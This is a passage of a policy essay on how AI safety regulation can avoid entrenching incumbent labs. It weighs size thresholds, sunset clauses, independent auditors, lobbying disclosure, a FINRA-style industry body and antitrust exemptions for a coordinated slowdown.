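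Culpepper thinks that public attention also lets governments play companies off against each other. Once the British government had decided after the crisis to restructure the large banks, each bank pursued its own interests. AI companies are at least as divided. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over Massachusetts and the Senate talks, and Nvidia disagrees with Anthropic about chips and open models. Officials can choose whichever company's request suits their own plans, as Sarkozy did with the mutual funds. Nvidia had the same money and lobbyists in its disputes over open weights and chip exports, but its campaign for open weights matched what Sacks already wanted, while its interest in selling chips abroad conflicted with Congress's fear of China. In December, members of both parties attacked its chief executive at hearings over chips that had allegedly reached China through another company.

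## Writing safety rules that do not protect incumbents

Amodei thinks that Silicon Valley libertarians are too quick to equate regulation with capture, and that people elsewhere are too quick to assume it restrains big companies. According to Fortune, he wrote that "it's complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of." If he is right, legislators can avoid much of the harm to competition by drafting carefully. A strict follower of Stigler would reply that incumbents are good at influencing the drafting, so a strong regulator will end up serving them whatever its founders intended. Governments have already tried most of the safeguards now proposed for AI, so there is some evidence on who is right.

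### Thresholds and expiry dates

A size threshold is the simplest safeguard, since a startup below it has nothing to comply with. Its weakness is that costs jump at the threshold. French companies take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that an unusual number stay just below that size. An AI startup might likewise keep a training run small to avoid an audit. Tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act replace the one big jump with several smaller ones, but each tier gives companies another threshold to lobby over.

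An expiry date makes a law lapse unless legislators renew it, so the companies that benefit from it have to defend it again after the panic has passed. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, which set expiry dates for state agencies. Most other states copied it, but about a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because reviews of expiring agencies took a lot of work and closed few of them. Renewal also depends on whether the legislature is functioning. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that warn each other about hackers, had broad support but lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 during a government shutdown.

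Expiry dates can also help incumbents. If safety duties lapse after five years, a company that dislikes them only has to wait until voters lose interest. It would be safer to put expiry dates on the provisions most likely to protect incumbents, such as restrictions on open weights, and make incident reporting permanent. The June draft of the Great American AI Act similarly limited its preemption of state laws to three years.

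### Preparing before an incident

Legislators who already have a bill when an accident happens, as the sponsors of both July House bills did, have less need to ask the company responsible how to write one. But few voters follow a bill before an accident, and Culpepper's research suggests that companies have the most influence when voters aren't paying attention. A bill drafted before an accident therefore needs public hearings and published comments as much as one drafted in a hurry after one.

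Officials also need their own account of what went wrong. After an American plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no part in certifying aircraft, can subpoena records and publish what it finds. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require developers to report incidents but would not let officials demand further documents. The public learned about the Hugging Face break-in mainly from the victim and OpenAI, and less candid companies could have left out whatever embarrassed them.

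The United States had an investigator for hacking incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022. The board had no subpoena power and had not been established by statute. The Trump administration disbanded it in January 2025 while it was investigating the hacking of American telephone companies. An AI investigator would probably need to be established by statute to last.

### Independent auditors

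The auditors and assessors that the FRONTIER Act would require have an obvious reason not to upset the developers who pay them.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. For some of the plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and that the plants polluted less.

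Congress could copy most of this design by having developers pay into a common fund, letting a public body choose the assessors, and having government staff repeat some tests. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organisations can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. Their employees may also hope to work for the developers later.

Another risk is that Congress, while trying not to entrench OpenAI, entrenches the first few AI assessors by licensing them. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, gives the example of the three big credit-rating agencies, which lobbied for an official designation that kept competitors out. He says the resulting oligopoly contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

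The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in its yearly report under the FRONTIER Act, would also have to say whether the assessors remain independent of the developers. GAO is a good choice because it doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but it can only report its findings. A law passed after the 2008 financial crisis requires GAO to review the oversight of FINRA, the brokers' regulator, every three years. Its 2012 review found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had given little attention to how FINRA governed itself and paid its executives. That finding was useful, but it came five years after FINRA began operating.

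### Expertise, disclosure and seats

A government with its own researchers can check what companies tell it. For example, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 6–10 months in 2025 and by 4–7 months in mid-2026. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites both sets of figures as evidence of the same trend. They measure different gaps, but a legislator who saw only the industry's figures would think the lead had collapsed.

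Such researchers are expensive and can leave for the companies they oversee. Von Knebel cites evidence that regulatory commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to industry in their final year. But he also cites studies finding that companies often prefer to hire the tougher regulators, presumably because they know the rules best. Banning such moves for a few years would reduce the temptation but also deter some good applicants. Funding is the more basic problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set up a new office in the Commerce Department without appropriating any money for it. If the office can't afford its own tests, it will have to trust the laboratories' results.

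Disclosing lobbying contacts takes comparatively little effort, but American law leaves large gaps. A person generally has to register as a lobbyist only after spending at least 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who calls the president needn't register. Lobbyists also don't have to name the officials they met. The Federal Communications Commission does better in many of its proceedings by requiring anyone who lobbies it privately to file a summary, usually within two business days. Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators publish each comment they receive and explain why they accepted or rejected it.

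Disclosure alone may not change much, since banks dominated the meetings on the Volcker rule even though the agencies published their logs.

Seats for small developers and open-source groups might help, if there are enough of them. The European Union's expert group on AI ethics had 52 members, only four of them ethicists, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". According to von Knebel, the group removed proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. A small company also has to spare someone to attend. Canada's energy regulator pays non-profit groups and individuals to prepare for its hearings, and an AI regulator could do the same for university researchers and people who maintain open models. The regulator would have to check who else was funding the recipients, since Nvidia or a large laboratory could easily fund a friendly group of "small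 developers".

### FINRA's record

Hassabis's proposed standards body would rely on several of these safeguards. His model for it is FINRA, which took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them, fines them and can expel them.

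The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and can inspect FINRA, overturn its penalties and remove its directors. FINRA's board must have more members from outside the industry than from within it. Small firms, which have up to 150 registered brokers, elect three board members, mid-sized firms one, and large firms three. About 90% of member firms are small and about 5% are large, so a large firm's vote counts for much more than a small firm's, although large firms employ most of the brokers.

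Small firms had more power before the merger, when every NASD member could vote on every contested seat. The members gave up that right when they approved the merger, and each received $35,000. Some small firms sued, saying NASD had misled them about how much it could pay, but a federal appeals court held in 2011 that NASD was immune.

The clearest evidence of favouritism concerns NASD in the 1990s. Dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz, in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), studied 100 heavily traded stocks and found that for 70 of them dealers almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. An SEC investigation concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers and had let them influence it too much. NASD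 had also zealously disciplined a newer kind of firm, which made money by trading quickly against the dealers' quotes, and had obstructed some of these firms when they applied to join. After the investigation, NASD had to reorganise and give outsiders a majority on its board.

The evidence on FINRA itself is thinner. Its membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023, but the financial crisis and falling commissions would have closed many small brokers anyway. Its fees look more likely to have favored large firms. For years it charged its highest rate, about 0.26%, on a firm's revenue between $25 million and $50 million, and less than 0.04% on revenue between $100 million and $5 billion. However, FINRA's penalty guidelines now set lower fines for small firms.

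Hassabis's critics can't assume that a federal agency would treat small firms better than FINRA does. In *The SEC and the Financial Industry* (2012), Stavros Gadinis compared SEC cases against brokers and found that the agency tended to treat large firms and their employees more leniently than small ones for similar violations.

### A body funded by three or four laboratories

FINRA's main protection against domination by one member is that thousands of firms fund it, and an AI version would lack that protection. If four laboratories each paid a quarter of a $200 million budget, any one of them could threaten to withhold $50 million. The four laboratories would also have more in common with each other than with a newcomer. NASD's treatment of the quick traders is a worrying precedent, because a body dominated by developers of closed models could do something similar to developers of open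 models by choosing tests that only a closed model can pass.

Such a body might also be lax with everyone. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) uses a model to show that a self-regulator that maximises its members' welfare will investigate fraud less often than customers would like. If the government threatens to investigate as well, the self-regulator investigates more, but only just enough to keep the government from doing so. How much it investigates therefore depends on how credible the government's threat is. That threat may be weak in AI, because CAISI, the most likely federal supervisor for an AI body, has a budget of $15 million, compared with about $2 billion for the SEC.

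Congress could make the funding more secure with a compulsory levy, set by a formula and collected by the Treasury. Drug companies pay similar fees towards the cost of reviewing their medicines, and a small company can get the fee waived for its first application. But the drug fees expire every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the agency will promise in return. Von Knebel associates the fees with faster approvals and more drugs being withdrawn for safety reasons. A permanent levy would at least avoid the regular bargaining.

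Courts may also require strong government supervision of a private AI body. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that barred a model from the American market could face the same objection, and the supervising agency would then need enough experts to judge the model independently.

The history of stockbroking also gives some reason to be wary of letting such a body coordinate a slowdown, as Hassabis wants. The New York Stock Exchange fixed its members' commissions for most of two centuries, and in 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply because the SEC supervised the exchange's rates. By then the SEC had decided to end fixed commissions, and the rates large investors paid soon fell sharply.

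### The antitrust exemption

In September 2026 Amodei asked that rival laboratories be allowed to coordinate on slowing development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as price fixing, whatever the justification, and judge most others by their effects on competition. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that most cooperation on safety might well survive this test, but calls a joint pause a hard case. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree to stop training, they are agreeing to produce less, which is what cartels do. An Anthropic essay that raised the idea of a joint pause prompted Felstead's June follow-up, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully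 Agree to Pause?*

A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a case in which a society of professional engineers had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence. AI companies would be making a similar argument, though perhaps with more at stake.

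The companies' fear of prosecution seems at least partly sincere. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's director, quoted in Just Security, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that even a mistaken fear can deter cooperation. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

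Officials were sceptical of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division wanted a strong AI industry but not unlawful collaboration. On 15 September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that companies asking for both regulations and an exemption set off "all of my alarm bells", according to Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse".

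Ferguson has a point that an antitrust exemption is more dangerous when combined with rules that keep outsiders out of the market, because a cartel usually fails if outsiders can enter and undercut it. Without such rules, customers would have more reason than rivals to complain if the leading developers slowed down.

In a lawsuit reported on 21 September, customers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Whatever the suit's merits, friendly federal officials wouldn't be enough to protect the companies, because private plaintiffs can also sue, usually for triple damages.

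Cooperation can also favour incumbents without any slowdown. Madhavi Singh examined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to Mythos so that they could fix security flaws. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors, and the security company CrowdStrike got access while smaller security firms did not. Withholding a dangerous model from the public was sensible, but Anthropic still had to choose which companies would get access first.

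### Alternatives to a broad exemption

Singh suggests a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department could attach limits, such as on how long access stays exclusive and what information members may share. These reviews often take months, but during the Covid-19 pandemic the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent requests within a week, and medical suppliers received letters that allowed them to work together on protective equipment. A laboratory that mainly fears prosecution could request a letter without waiting for Congress.

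Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a narrower exemption on 23 July, in the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information, help each other or jointly delay a model to address listed dangers, including weapons, loss of control and distillation by China. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those dangers, and notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that made the dangers worse. Just Security's contributors consider abuse highly unlikely, but they advised the sponsors and support the bill.

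The exclusive-purpose requirement is strict and may cause trouble over distillation, which laboratories have both security and commercial reasons to stop. A court that read "exclusively" literally might protect hardly anyone, while one that read it generously might let incumbents act together against competitors. Congress could reduce the problem by leaving distillation out, or by requiring approval instead of notice for a joint delay.

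| Option | Could it cover a joint slowdown? | Does it protect against private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law on research ventures | No, it excludes limits on output | Partly; it can limit damages to the actual loss |
| Business review letter | Yes, if the Justice Department agrees | No |
| New guidelines from the two agencies | Yes, in general terms | No |
| The Schiff–Banks bill | Yes, with notice to the department | Yes, if the company proves its defence |
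| A law that orders a slowdown | Yes, and the companies need no agreement | Largely |

The last option needs no antitrust exemption, because competitors may lobby together for a law and don't form a cartel by obeying it. If the laboratories want a slowdown that binds all of them, they can ask Congress to impose one, and elected officials would then decide how long it lasts. Congress would be slow to act, which matters if a danger appears within weeks, so there is still a case for a narrow emergency exemption.

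Most of the antitrust experts polled in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Ferguson might agree to guidance, since he had dissented when the FTC withdrew the old guidelines. The two agencies had also asked the public in February for ideas about replacing them.

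Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But as of early December 2026, public reporting showed no exemption in force, no new guidelines for AI companies and no ruling on the subscribers' claims. Laboratories could still slow down individually, as Anthropic did in November, and lobby together for a law.

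### Who guards the safeguards

Each of these safeguards gives incumbents something new to capture. They can hire the government's experts, befriend the assessors, fund the small developers' representatives and lobby to move the thresholds. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. The accounting firm KPMG later hired people from the board, and some KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG could then improve its paperwork on those audits in advance. The board had its own budget and statute and still failed to prevent this, so one might conclude that adding another body to oversee the regulator won't help.

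But KPMG got caught, and it dismissed the partners involved. Several people faced criminal charges, and the firm paid $50 million in 2019. Safeguards that can be corrupted are still useful if they make corruption more difficult and more likely to be discovered. An incumbent can win over one official more easily than it can win over all three of an assessor it didn't choose, a government laboratory that repeats the tests, and a congressional auditor who reports on both. This works only if the three don't all depend on the same companies for money and jobs, and there is a real danger that they will, because the field has so few experts.

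Having no regulator also favours companies willing to risk other people's safety and those with enough money to survive an accident. It leaves the government free to improvise, as it did in June when Amazon's warning helped to take Anthropic's models offline. Sacks is right that incumbents would try to influence an AI regulator, but they already influence the officials who act without one, and small developers have no hearing or published record they can use to object.
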